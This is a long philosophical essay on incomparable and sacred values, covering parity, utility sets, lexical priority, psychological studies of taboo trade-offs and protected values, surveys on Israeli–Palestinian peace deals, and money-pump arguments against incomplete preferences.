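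Chang's best objection, in the same volume, is that a decree can settle a borderline case of a vague word but not a hard comparison. Once we decide to call a borderline man bald, nothing is left to investigate, but if the woman declares that the law is the better career, she still has not found out how the two careers compare. The same is true when the stakes are low, as when a teacher arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's. Defenders of vagueness can reply that "better" is tied to what people ought to do, and that no decision about a word could settle that. Chang answers that vagueness would then no longer explain why the choice is hard. This seems a fair complaint if vagueness is only a matter of where to draw the line for using a word, but the gradual change that Broome described still needs explaining.

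Donald Regan, a philosopher and legal scholar, defended the simpler view that either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and the woman does not know which. The main objection is that learning more often does not settle the question. She could practise both professions for ten years, talk to everyone who had tried both, and still think that neither was better. Regan can answer that we cannot know some truths. But he then has to accept that there is an exact salary, perhaps 83,412 dollars, at which law becomes the better career, and that nobody may ever find out what it is.

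Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) give a more recent argument for complete rankings, based on the logic of ordinary language. In *The case for comparability*, they argue that for every comparative expression, if two things can each be assessed for the quality it describes, one has at least as much of that quality as the other. They count Chang as an opponent because things on a par break this rule as they define it. The rule is compatible with Regan's view. It is also compatible with Broome's, because each way of making "better" precise ranks the careers.

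Some of their arguments start from what they call Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the good one is better. Suppose that by some standard L⁺ just counts as a good career and L just fails to. If M is also good by that standard, it is better than L, and statement 1 is false. If M is not good, L⁺ is better than M, and statement 3 is false. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to the arguments from this principle. Someone who believes in incomparability could deny the principle, or deny that any standard falls between L and L⁺. Neither denial is absurd, but both have a drawback, because "this one is good, that one isn't, and this one is no better" sounds close to a contradiction.

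### One utility function or many

Economists usually represent a ranking with a *utility function*, which assigns each option a real number and gives better options higher numbers. For a function u,

A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B).

A function that assigns each option a real number ranks every pair of options, because for any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other. It therefore cannot represent a view that leaves careers L and M unranked. Giving both careers the same number would make them equal, and the extra 1,000 dollars would then make one better than the other.

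A set of functions can represent the gap. Call the set U. Then

A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U.

Suppose that U has two members, u₁ and u₂, with these invented scores:

| Career | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law (L) | 70 | 50 |
| Law with 1,000 dollars more (L⁺) | 70.1 | 50.1 |
| Music (M) | 60 | 60 |

Both functions rank L⁺ above L, so the extra money is an improvement. Each legal career is better than music (M) on one function but not on the other, so neither career can be ranked against music. If every further 1,000 dollars adds another 0.1 to the legal career's score, a rise of more than 100,000 dollars a year makes that career better than music on both functions.

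Such a set exists for any ranking in which "at least as good as" is transitive and everything is at least as good as itself. The set can consist of one function for each option X, which gives 1 to every option at least as good as X and 0 to the rest. If A is at least as good as B, A scores 1 whenever B does. If A is not at least as good as B, the function for B gives B a 1 and A a 0.

The functions represent different things depending on how one explains the gap. For Broome, each could be one way of making "better career" precise. For Regan, they could be rival guesses at the one true ranking. For the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one, so each function could represent one permissible set of preferences.

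If each option gets a range of scores, and one option counts as better only when its whole range is higher, a clear improvement may not count as better. Suppose the career L has the range 50 to 70, and L⁺, the same job with more pay, has the range 50.1 to 70.1. These ranges overlap almost completely, so L⁺ would not count as better than L. Chang raises a related difficulty in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, arguing that ranges of this kind are incompatible with parity.

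A set of functions can also describe a person who has no single rate of exchange in the park. Let s be the number of unjustified searches and a the number of assaults, and let each function have the form

u(s, a) = −s − k·a,

where k is the number of searches that preventing one assault would justify. Suppose that k can be anything from 10 to 50. A plan that prevents five assaults is then better than doing nothing if it involves fewer than 50 searches, and worse if it involves more than 250. Between those numbers there is no ranking. A person with this set of functions is like the woman choosing a career. She has no exact rate, but she will agree to a sufficiently good offer.

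If k can be zero or any positive number, a plan that involves even one search is never better overall than doing nothing, however many assaults it prevents, because the function with k = 0 still counts it as worse. The plan is never worse overall either, because some function with a high enough k counts it as better. Chang doubts that many pairs of options stay unranked whatever the amounts, since a large enough salary could make one of two careers better.

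### Absolute priority

The lawyer may have a quite different ranking in mind. If liberty has *absolute* or *lexical* priority, the plan with fewer unjustified searches is always better, and assaults matter only when two plans involve the same number of searches. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only if the first letters match. In symbols, (s, a) is better than (s′, a′) if and only if

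s < s′, or s = s′ and a < a′.

Absolute priority ranks every pair of plans, but it allows no trade, because no fall in assaults can make up for one additional search. James Griffin called this relation "trumping" and counted it as a form of incommensurability. Trumping is nearly the opposite of incomparability, although both can lead a person to refuse every offer.

A single utility function can sometimes represent absolute priority. Searches come in whole numbers, so we can use

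u(s, a) = −s − a/(a + 1).

Each search takes a full point off a plan's score, while all the assaults together take off less than one point, however many there are. The lawyer can therefore give the plans numbers without being committed to trading one value for the other.

If the more important value varies continuously, no single function can assign numbers to the options that match their ranking. At each level of that value, take two options that differ only in the less important one. The function must give them different numbers, which leaves a gap between the two. Gaps for different levels cannot overlap, because every option at a higher level ranks above every option at a lower one. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so there cannot be a separate gap for every level.

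Absolute priority is hard to accept in practice. Chang describes an emergency-room doctor who could save more lives by working 20 hours a day instead of 16. If saving lives had absolute priority over the pleasure of eating, the doctor would do wrong whenever she stopped for a good dinner. The lawyer faces a similar problem, because almost any police patrol risks an unjustified search. A city that gave absolute priority to avoiding such searches could hardly consider assaults at all.

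A weaker version gives one value priority only up to or beyond a threshold. Some moderate theories of moral duty, for example, forbid lying for the sake of good results but allow it to prevent a nuclear war. The lawyer might likewise refuse the searches however many assaults there were, but allow them if the police were looking for a bomb. Nothing the commander could offer in an ordinary dispute about the park would come near that threshold.

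The lawyer's judgment of a city that goes ahead with the searches depends on whether she believes in absolute priority or in incomparability. If avoiding unjustified searches has absolute priority over preventing assaults, the city has chosen the worse policy. If the two policies are incomparable, she can deny that the searches are an improvement, but she cannot say that the city would have done better without them.

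## Do people really refuse to trade some values?

The civil liberties lawyer says she would refuse every offer. Philosophers usually take such a statement as given and ask what could justify it. Psychologists have tested such statements by making offers to people who say they would refuse and recording their reactions. They call a value *sacred* or *protected* if its holder says it may not be exchanged for money or other ordinary goods. The definition depends only on what people say, so someone who meets it might still accept an offer.

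### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

Most people find it shameful to sell a vote. Choosing which of two patients gets the only available liver seems terrible to them, but not shameful. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) calls the sale a *taboo trade-off*, because it exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary one, and the choice between patients a *tragic trade-off*, because both values are sacred. The paper draws on Joseph Raz's idea that someone who would put a price on companionship is not capable of it. If people think this way, we would expect them to lose respect for an official who even considers a taboo trade, and to lose more the longer he considers it.

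To test this, the psychologists gave 228 people one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages care at a large hospital. In the taboo versions, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or keep the money for equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic versions, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. Robert decided either quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought, and the participants then rated what he did.

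On a scale of outrage from 1 to 7, long thought raised the average from 3.23 to 4.48 when the choice was between a life and money, but lowered it from 4.37 to 3.18 when the choice was between two lives. Readers were most lenient towards Robert when he immediately spent the money on Johnny (1.51), and harshest when he thought for a long time and kept it (5.71). They also thought less of him if he hesitated before saving the boy.

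The story changed the length and the difficulty of the decision together, so readers may have disliked Robert for finding the choice hard rather than for taking his time. The choice was also not simply between money and a life, because better equipment and better doctors would presumably save other patients. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade once somebody redescribes it as tragic or routine. A director who said the million dollars would save three other children might have escaped most of the outrage for the same decision. Kouzakova and colleagues' work on presenting value conflicts as conflicts of interests also suggests that redescribing a conflict can change how people respond to it.

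People also disagree about which trades are taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from campus political groups about five ordinary purchases, such as food and legal defence, and nine that the law forbids or restricts, including votes, organs and adoption rights for orphans. The average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the others. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by either kind, while socialists were more offended by the ordinary purchases than any other group was. The comparison is rough because only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists met the criteria for those groups, but it suggests that a taboo depends partly on a person's community.

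Mainstream liberals and conservatives were also more willing to volunteer against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights if they had just read the list of taboo trades. The psychologists called this *moral cleansing* because they theorised that even thinking about such trades makes people feel contaminated. They acknowledged that the list might instead have made the threat seem more real.

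Another of their experiments came closer to testing whether people would pay for a principle. The 330 participants played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio, and set the price of a fire policy for a house in a high-risk area. The company needed to charge 1,000 dollars there, or 430 if it charged everyone the same. Some participants then learned that the high-risk area was 70 per cent Black and could revise their price. Of the 52 with the most liberal views on race, 27 lowered it, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. The liberals' average reduction was 190 dollars, a third of the 570 needed to move from the high-risk price to the equal one. In a companion experiment, liberals had been the harshest critics of an executive who refused to insure such areas. People seem to find it easier to condemn someone else's trade than to give up all of the gain themselves, even when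 the money is imaginary.

### Protected values and counterexamples

*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) proposes that people who refuse a trade are following a rule about actions, and that they object to taking part in the transaction whatever its results. This would explain why people who want to protect forests often say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if their purchase would change nothing. It would also explain why many of them say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. Lim and Baron suggest that such people probably think in general rules, such as "do not kill" or "do not harm the environment".

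People may adopt a general rule without thinking of the exceptions. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, compare this with agreeing that all apples are red. In the first of seven experiments, they read 50 students a list of 13 actions and asked whether each would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. The students said "never" 57 per cent of the time. Ninety per cent said it about a company dumping its rubbish in a local river, although it is not hard to imagine an emergency in which the alternative would be worse.

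The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would make the forbidden actions acceptable. The students managed this for about half of their refusals, but withdrew only 10 per cent of them. In a later experiment with 63 people, the proportion of "never" answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent for the actions they had to reconsider, and hardly changed for the rest. Of the 51 refusals that people reconsidered, they dropped 17, kept 18 because they could think of no exception, and kept the other 16 even though they had just written down an exception.

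These 16 cases are hard to interpret. Some people may have been careless or thought their example too far-fetched to count. Those who gave way may have done so partly because the instructions told them that many people can imagine good enough benefits if they try. The exceptions were often exchanges of like for like, such as giving up some lives to save more lives. Someone who accepts such an exchange can still refuse to exchange lives for money.

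Later studies have replicated only some of the findings on protected values. Earlier work had linked these values to *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm we cause more severely than equal or greater harm we allow. A person with this bias might reject a vaccine that kills 100 children and saves 1,000. But *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that in environmental scenarios, people with protected values more often felt obliged to act. Describing the outcomes as gains or losses did not sway people who held such values strongly, but it did sway those who held few. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* reproduced the apparent indifference to quantity with only one of two methods of measuring preferences, so that indifference may be partly a product of how researchers ask the question.

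### Small and improbable harms

A person who says that no benefit could justify the loss of a species can face a more searching question, which is whether she would accept a tiny risk of that loss. In standard decision theory, a loss of size D that occurs with probability p counts as an expected loss of p × D. If D is infinite, p × D is infinite too, however small p is, so she should refuse every risk. If she accepts a risk p in return for a certain benefit B, then

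p × D ≤ B, and therefore D ≤ B/p.

Someone who accepts a one-in-ten-million risk of losing the species in exchange for a benefit must place a finite value on the species, but that value could be up to ten million times the value of the benefit.

Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause allergic reactions or wipe out wild species. They counted a value as protected if the person said such a harm was acceptable only at zero risk, or not even then. The table gives the percentage of cases in which people approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

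| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 85.5 | 43.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4 | 28.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6 | 9.6 |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7 | 7.5 |

In 43 per cent of the cases where people said that no risk above zero was acceptable, they had just approved the wheat at a risk of one in ten million. In the other 57 per cent, people turned down a guaranteed benefit, which in some versions was halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of harm. The values they called protected may not have been absolute, but people treated them very differently from ordinary values.

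People might accept tiny risks because they treat them as zero, or because the rule they follow does not cover risks. Someone who would never kill for money can drive to work without inconsistency, since driving is not killing. The last experiment therefore also varied how many times the harm would happen, from once to 125 times. A rule against an action should apply equally to one instance and to 125, but people accepted fewer harms as the number grew, whether or not the value was protected. They also accepted harms to protected values less often if they had answered questions about their values first (18 per cent of the time) than if they had rated the harms first (36 per cent). Saying that a value is absolute may make people hold to it more firmly afterwards.

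Two protected values can also conflict, and if neither may ever give way, no choice is permissible. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being President of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights laws. When both programmes served protected values, people said in only 7 per cent of cases that cutting either would be wrong, and in 66 per cent they saw nothing immoral in cutting one to spare the other. In 23 per cent of cases they said that such choices can always be avoided, about twice the figure for ordinary values. Baron and Leshner used a looser definition of a protected value here, which covered cases where people refused only because they feared a slippery slope. Even so, people who call several values absolute often seem not to have considered what they would do if these conflicted.

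Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", and suggested that mediators could soften them with the same questions. But almost all of their participants were paid a few dollars to answer questions about remote policies, so they had little reason to defend their first answers.

### Money and symbolic concessions

For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the occupied territories, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everybody in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer. Some also said that no benefit to their people could justify the compromise. These *moral absolutists*, as the researchers called them, made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students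 and more than 80 per cent of the refugees.

The researchers randomly split each group into thirds. One third read a peace deal that required a painful compromise, another read the same deal with an added material benefit, and the last read it with an added symbolic concession from the other side. Each group considered two deals, one of which appears here.

| Respondents | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
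|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel 1 billion dollars a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to their homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine 1 billion dollars a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
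| Students | Palestinians recognise the sacred and historic right of the Jewish people to Israel | Israel pays Palestine 1 billion dollars a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |

People who opposed the compromise without calling it unthinkable reacted to the money with less anger and less support for violent opposition, as an economist would expect. In all three groups, however, the added benefit made moral absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. Some deals offered a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of attack, instead of money, and this also backfired, at least among the settlers. So the absolutists seem to have resented any attempt to make up for the compromise with ordinary benefits, not just the insult of a cash offer.

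The symbolic concessions reduced their opposition. They roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger or disgust, and the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. If 40 per cent of a group would otherwise have been intensely angry, halving the odds would leave about 25 per cent, not 20. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by about three quarters, though the evidence on violence was somewhat weaker for settlers than for refugees. The researchers had designed the concessions to add nothing practical to the deals, and respondents who read about them were no more confident that the deal would lead to peace or to a Palestinian state.

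The experiments measured outrage and support for violence, partly by asking people to predict how their own side would react. They did not test whether anyone would accept a deal, and a person may be less furious about a peace deal but still vote against it. All the deals were hypothetical. The samples are still a strength because, as *Reframing Sacred Values* points out, studies of sacred values more often rely on American college student volunteers.

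Political leaders gave similar answers in interviews quoted by Ginges and colleagues. In June 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas government, said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinian tragedy of 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once Israel felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Both men wanted an acknowledgement before discussing terms, which suggests that a symbolic concession may open a negotiation without settling it.

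A more recent survey looked for deals that both peoples would prefer to the existing situation. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, interviewed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in the spring of 2022. They divided a peace deal into eight issues, including settlements, prisoners, water and access to holy sites. Each issue could change or stay as it was, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible deals. Each person ranked eight of them, then placed the status quo in the ranking. The researchers used these rankings to estimate how much each change was worth to the average person on each side, then added up the values for every deal. By these estimates, the average Israeli and the average Palestinian would both prefer 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo.

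All 55 include Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change that Israelis valued most. Recognition would not change any border or cost money, so its importance to Israelis fits the finding that symbolic concessions matter. The best deals for both sides combined recognition with practical improvements, such as freedom of movement. One of these deals left the settlements and Israeli military control unchanged, and many Palestinians would presumably reject it as a final agreement.

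The method cannot show whether any particular person would refuse to trade. It assumes that respondents can trade one issue for another, and represents a deal's value as a sum,

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈,

where x is 1 if an issue changes and 0 if it does not, and β is the value of the change. An absolute refusal to give up Jerusalem would appear in this sum only as a large negative number, and averaging it with other people's answers would make it smaller. The rankings themselves are more direct evidence. A quarter of the Israelis put the status quo above all eight deals they saw, as did about 5 per cent of the Palestinians. They may have been refusing on principle, or may simply have disliked those eight deals.

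Exposure to violence among Israelis reduced the number of deals acceptable to both sides. The analysis found 23 such deals for Israelis who had been victims or knew one (the paper's conclusion gives 29) and 99 for other Israelis. The survey took place before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, so the 55 deals do not show what either people would accept now.

### Absolutes, postures and rules of thumb

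Negotiators often suspect that a person who calls a demand non-negotiable is holding out for a better offer, and Baron and Leshner agree that this is common in negotiations. But people also refuse in anonymous questionnaires, where there is no one to bargain with, and Baron and Leshner cite earlier evidence from Baron and Spranca that such answers are not mere posturing. The reactions of the settlers and Palestinians do not look like haggling either. Someone holding out for money should have welcomed a billion dollars a year and been indifferent to a concession with no practical value. Respondents to a political survey may still exaggerate to send a message to the other side, and leaders have an obvious reason to do so.

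Refusal might instead be a rule that saves thought. Nobody has time to work out how much money would justify each possible risk to a child, and a person who never considers the question will rarely go wrong. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare defended some firm rules on similar grounds. Most terrorists believe they are serving the greater good, and nearly all have been wrong, so it is better never to commit terrorism even when it seems justified. This account explains why people who call an action unacceptable whatever the benefits can often think of an exception when asked for one. However, few people give it as their own reason. When Baron and Leshner offered the answer that justified exceptions exist but people cannot recognise them, respondents chose it in only 9 per cent of cases. In 38 per cent, they said they could not imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable.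 They may still be following a rule without having thought about why it is useful.

Some refusals may be a reaction to the form of the question. *What's bad is easy* cites Tetlock's finding that people typically treat a trade as taboo when asked to express something like freedom in an unfamiliar measure, such as dollars. The lawyer might angrily refuse to name a price per search but be willing to discuss whether a bomb threat would justify a search. Her refusal would then be weak evidence about whether she has a limit.

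Showing that a refusal is absolute is harder, because no experiment can test every possible offer. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) also note in *The price of your soul* that researchers usually cannot carry out the outcomes of such choices in a laboratory. The best evidence comes from people who turned down large, certain benefits to avoid minute risks, and from absolutists who grew angrier as the offer improved. These results show that people can very strongly resist a particular kind of offer, but they don't rule out that a different offer would succeed. The symbolic concessions suggest that some people may have an offer they would accept. Even if the lawyer gives liberty absolute priority over order, she might accept a search policy that protected liberty better somewhere else.

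Giving way under questioning does not prove that the original refusal was insincere. The person may have noticed a real exception or given in to pressure. Other people's opinions can change even extreme commitments. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, a study of supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, reports that participants became less willing to fight and die for a value after learning that their peers were less willing. The change was no smaller for sacred values, but the news made participants much angrier when the value was sacred, so they evidently cared about these values even as they reported being less willing to fight for them.

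Baron and Leshner stress that their results do not show how people behave, since someone who sincerely wants to protect endangered species may still buy products that harm them. She may feel guilty about the purchase and still hold the value. A survey also cannot show whether a value really should never be traded away. Settlers and refugees might all refuse every offer and be mistaken, or all accept one and betray something that mattered more.

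A stated refusal is most useful for predicting how someone will react to an offer. Ginges and colleagues asked people whether any benefit could justify a compromise, and the answers predicted whether an offer of money would placate or enrage them. *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent paper, likewise warns that trying to buy off committed fighters could backfire, though it acknowledges that calculation may also play a large part in struggles over power and resources. A mediator who is told that something is not for sale therefore has good reason to leave money out of the first offer and ask what acknowledgement the other side could give.

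## How can a choice be rational when the options cannot be ranked?

A police chief who cannot rank two plans for the park still has to tell his officers what to do tonight. The economist Amartya Sen (1997) noted in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging the options, and he built his account of rational choice partly on this fact.

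### Choosing an option that no other beats

The usual advice is to choose the best option, meaning one at least as good as every other. Sen called such an option *optimal*. He called an option *maximal* if no available option is better. For a set of options S,

x is optimal if and only if x is at least as good as every y in S;

x is maximal if and only if no y in S is better than x.

Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be optimal. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* illustrates this with a choice between saving a life, winning a sum of money and winning a slightly larger sum. Someone who cannot rank saving the life against winning either sum has no optimal option, but she has two maximal ones, saving the life and winning the larger sum.

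The rule excludes more options than one might expect. Suppose the chief again accepts a range of 10 to 50 searches for each assault prevented, and has four plans to choose from.

| Plan | Searches | Assaults prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 100 | 5 |
| Clumsy | 120 | 5 |
| Heavy | 300 | 5 |

The heavy plan is over the limit of 250 searches for five assaults, so it is worse than doing nothing. The clumsy plan is worse than the light one. The chief may therefore choose either the light plan or no searches at all. If he had no idea how many searches an assault was worth, the only thing counting against the clumsy and heavy plans would be their extra searches, and both would still be worse than the light plan.

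In his 2016 lecture *Reason and Justice*, Sen argues that reasoning about justice can be complete once it has identified a maximal option, meaning one that no available alternative beats. The donkey in the old story starves between two haystacks because neither is better. It overlooks that either haystack is a maximal choice, while starving is not, because eating from either one would be better.

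Many decision theorists agree that a rational person may leave some options unranked. *Completeness*, the requirement to rank every pair of options, is an axiom of standard utility theory, but according to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Leonard Savage, Robert Aumann and others argued against treating it as a requirement of rationality. Its defenders often say that people do choose in the end. A choice does not reveal a ranking, however, if the person might have chosen differently the next day.

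Uncertainty makes maximality harder to apply. Suppose Nora, the woman who could not rank a legal career and a musical one, must choose between two envelopes. One holds the legal contract and the other holds the musical one, and a coin tossed out of her sight decided which is which. Whichever contract is in the left envelope pays an extra 1,000 dollars a year. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the view that Nora must prefer the left envelope, because it gives her the same chances of the same careers with more money. A rival rule lets her take either, because however the coin fell, the bonus is too small to make the left contract better than the right one. The first view seems right, because Nora would take the left envelope whatever relative weight she finally gave to the two careers.

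Someone who rejects completeness may have to revise other axioms too. *Independence* is the principle that if one option is better than another, mixing each with the same third option in the same proportions preserves that ranking. *Negative Dominance* is the principle that one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that these two plausible-sounding principles conflict if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. The paper keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence.

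### The money pump

The best-known objection to unranked options is that they expose a person to a sure loss. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a new professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. He holds A, and the dean offers him C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging 20 dollars for each swap. He accepts each time because he prefers the new contract. He ends with the contract he started with and has lost 60 dollars.

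Nora's preferences are not cyclic, but she may seem just as vulnerable to losing money through a series of swaps as someone whose preferences are. Let A be the legal career at 100,000 dollars a year, B the musical career, and A⁻ the legal career at 99,000. She prefers A to A⁻ and cannot rank B against either. If she holds a contract for A, maximality permits her to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A⁻. These two permissible swaps leave her with 1,000 dollars a year less. In a single choice among all three, maximality would not have permitted her to choose A⁻, because A is better.

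This version, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, allows the loss but doesn't force it, because Nora may also keep A or stop at B. It therefore wouldn't reliably make money from her, so Gustafsson designed a sequence of four offers that is supposed to force the loss. Nora holds A and knows the whole sequence in advance. The sequence ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

1. Swap A for law at 99,000 dollars.
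2. Swap A for law at 98,000 dollars.
3. Swap A for music at the normal salary.
4. Swap A for music at 1,000 dollars below the normal salary.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps A. Gustafsson reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer she cannot rank the options, so she might rationally take either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the badly paid musical career, which is worse than the normal one, and could not get her anything better than the normal one. So she should accept the third offer. This means that her choice at the second offer is between law at 98,000 and music, and again she might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with law at 98,000, and could not get her anything better than law at 99,000. So she should accept the first offer, and she loses 1,000 dollars a year compared with refusing all four.

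### Letting past choices count

An obvious reply is that Nora can refuse all four offers without going against her preferences. Elliott Thornley turns this into a general policy in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an essay about whether advanced AI systems would have to maximise expected utility. The policy is never to choose an option that one considers worse than another already turned down. By the fourth offer, Nora has turned down the normal musical salary, so she refuses the lower one and keeps A.

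Thornley argues that the policy never makes a person act against her preferences if they are transitive and she knows the offers in advance. If Nora turned down X and the policy now makes her choose C although she prefers B, it must exclude B because B is worse than X. C is worse than B, so it is also worse than X. But then everything she could still get was worse than X, and knowing the offers in advance, she would have taken X.

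The policy resembles what the philosopher Edward McClennen called *resolute choice*, sticking to a plan even when one would have chosen differently without it. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes McClennen's idea as a cooperative arrangement between a person's present and future selves, and questions whether people are psychologically capable of it. This doubt is serious when the later self would prefer to break the arrangement, but Nora's later self would not, so she needs much less willpower.

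Gustafsson considers six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all. He thinks that people who escape the money pump by acting against their preferences are irrational at that moment, and that if they escape by changing their preferences, the original ones were at fault. Neither objection applies to someone who sticks to a plan only as long as she does not prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required people to stick to plans in this way, but he denies that it does. By the fourth offer, the normal musical salary is no longer available. Nora's earlier refusal of it is a sunk cost, and only the options still open to her should matter.

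This principle is central to the dispute. It is persuasive about money already spent on a bad investment, but less so about plans, which people make partly because their reasons at each later step won't settle what to do. Gustafsson's caution also has an odd result. Even if Nora knows she will keep to her policy, he would have her pay 1,000 dollars a year to avoid something she knows she won't do. He replies that whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what she will in fact do later. But it can surely depend on what she has good reason to expect she will do.

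If the orchestra unexpectedly halves Nora's salary, she may prefer law at 99,000 dollars, but a policy of never accepting less than she once refused would keep her in the worse job. She should then drop the policy. Accepting the lower legal salary would not show that she is irrational, because she could not have foreseen the pay cut.

Another reply is to choose a whole plan at the outset. Nora compares the plans by where they end, rules out any that end in A⁻, and follows one of the others. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), gives theorems showing that a person with unranked options need not follow a plan that is worse than another available one. A commenter on the post objected that someone who has locked in a plan behaves as if her ranking were complete. Petersen answered that her behaviour does not reveal a ranking, because she might choose a different plan if she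 faced the same options again.

### Raz and Chang on the will

These replies protect Nora from loss, but they do not settle which career she should take. Joseph Raz thought that reasons often cannot settle such a choice. On what he called the rationalist view, a person must take the option that reasons support most strongly. On the classical view, which he preferred, reasons typically make several options eligible, and the person's will selects one. Nora can take up the clarinet because of what is good about music, without also needing a reason against law. If she wants one eligible option more, that might explain her choice, but Raz did not think it gave her an additional reason for it.

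Her choice can still change what she has reason to do later. After ten years she will have pupils who depend on her and a skill that took thousands of hours to acquire. These are ordinary reasons to stay, and she has them because she made a choice that her reasons at the time did not settle.

Suppose Nora has strong reasons to pursue both music and law, but the two careers are on a par, so her reasons do not settle which to choose. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) holds that Nora's will can then do more than select a career. She can commit herself to music and so create a new reason to pursue it. Commitment cannot make it rational for her to take a law job at 99,000 dollars when she could have the same job at 100,000, because her reasons already settle that choice.

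A promise creates a reason through an existing norm that people should keep their promises. But Chang (2013), in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, argues that a person's commitment to someone she loves is itself the source of her special reasons, with no norm behind it. Chang also uses the will to explain why some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or to go scuba diving. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang (2009) doubts that passive facts about their psychology can explain this difference.

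It is hard to see how anyone could create a reason by willing it. If Nora can create a reason to play the clarinet, she can presumably cancel it whenever she does not feel like practising, and a reason she can cancel at will hardly binds her. Chang raises the general worry herself in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* and argues that appeals to social practices, interests or values do not adequately explain such a power. Raz's account avoids this problem because pupils and skills are familiar kinds of reasons. But it explains less about the first day, when Nora has no pupils and may already feel that she is meant to be a musician.

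### Restating the end

In Henry Richardson's method, *specification*, a person revises her ends instead of choosing between them. She makes an end more precise by adding where, when, how or by whom it will be pursued. Whatever satisfies the new version must also satisfy the old one, and the additions must be relevant to the point of the original. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo 2016) presents the method as a way to keep a stable connection between an ethical theory's foundations and its application to cases.

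The city told its police to "keep order". The chief might specify this as making the park safe enough for people to use after dark without fear of attack, through lighting, patrols and searches of people whom an officer has particular grounds to suspect. Police who do this are still keeping order. The new wording reflects the view that order matters in a park because people should be able to use it. A teenager who stays at home to avoid the searches loses the use of the park as much as one who stays at home for fear of assault. Understood this way, order gives the commander no reason to search everyone, so it no longer conflicts with liberty.

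The rule "Keep order, except where this would restrict liberty" would also remove the clash, but only by giving liberty priority. It leaves out the purpose of order, and an officer could not tell what she may do under it. Richardson tests a specification by whether it fits the person's other ends and considered judgements. The chief can apply this test by considering a bomb threat. If he thinks officers should search everyone near the threatened building, he has to add that exception and explain why it does not extend to ordinary assaults.

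The commander may still object. If he understands order as the fewest possible assaults, the new wording leaves out part of what he wanted, and some people may suffer attacks that general searches would have prevented. A chief who uses specification can and must admit this loss. Dworkin would have had to say that order, correctly understood, never required the searches, whereas the chief can say that it once did and that he has changed the end he pursues.

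### Is it arbitrary choice under another name?

A sceptic may say that it would be easier for Nora to toss a coin. Raz says her will can decide when her reasons do not, and Chang calls the decision a commitment. A chief who wants fewer searches can write a specification that has that result.

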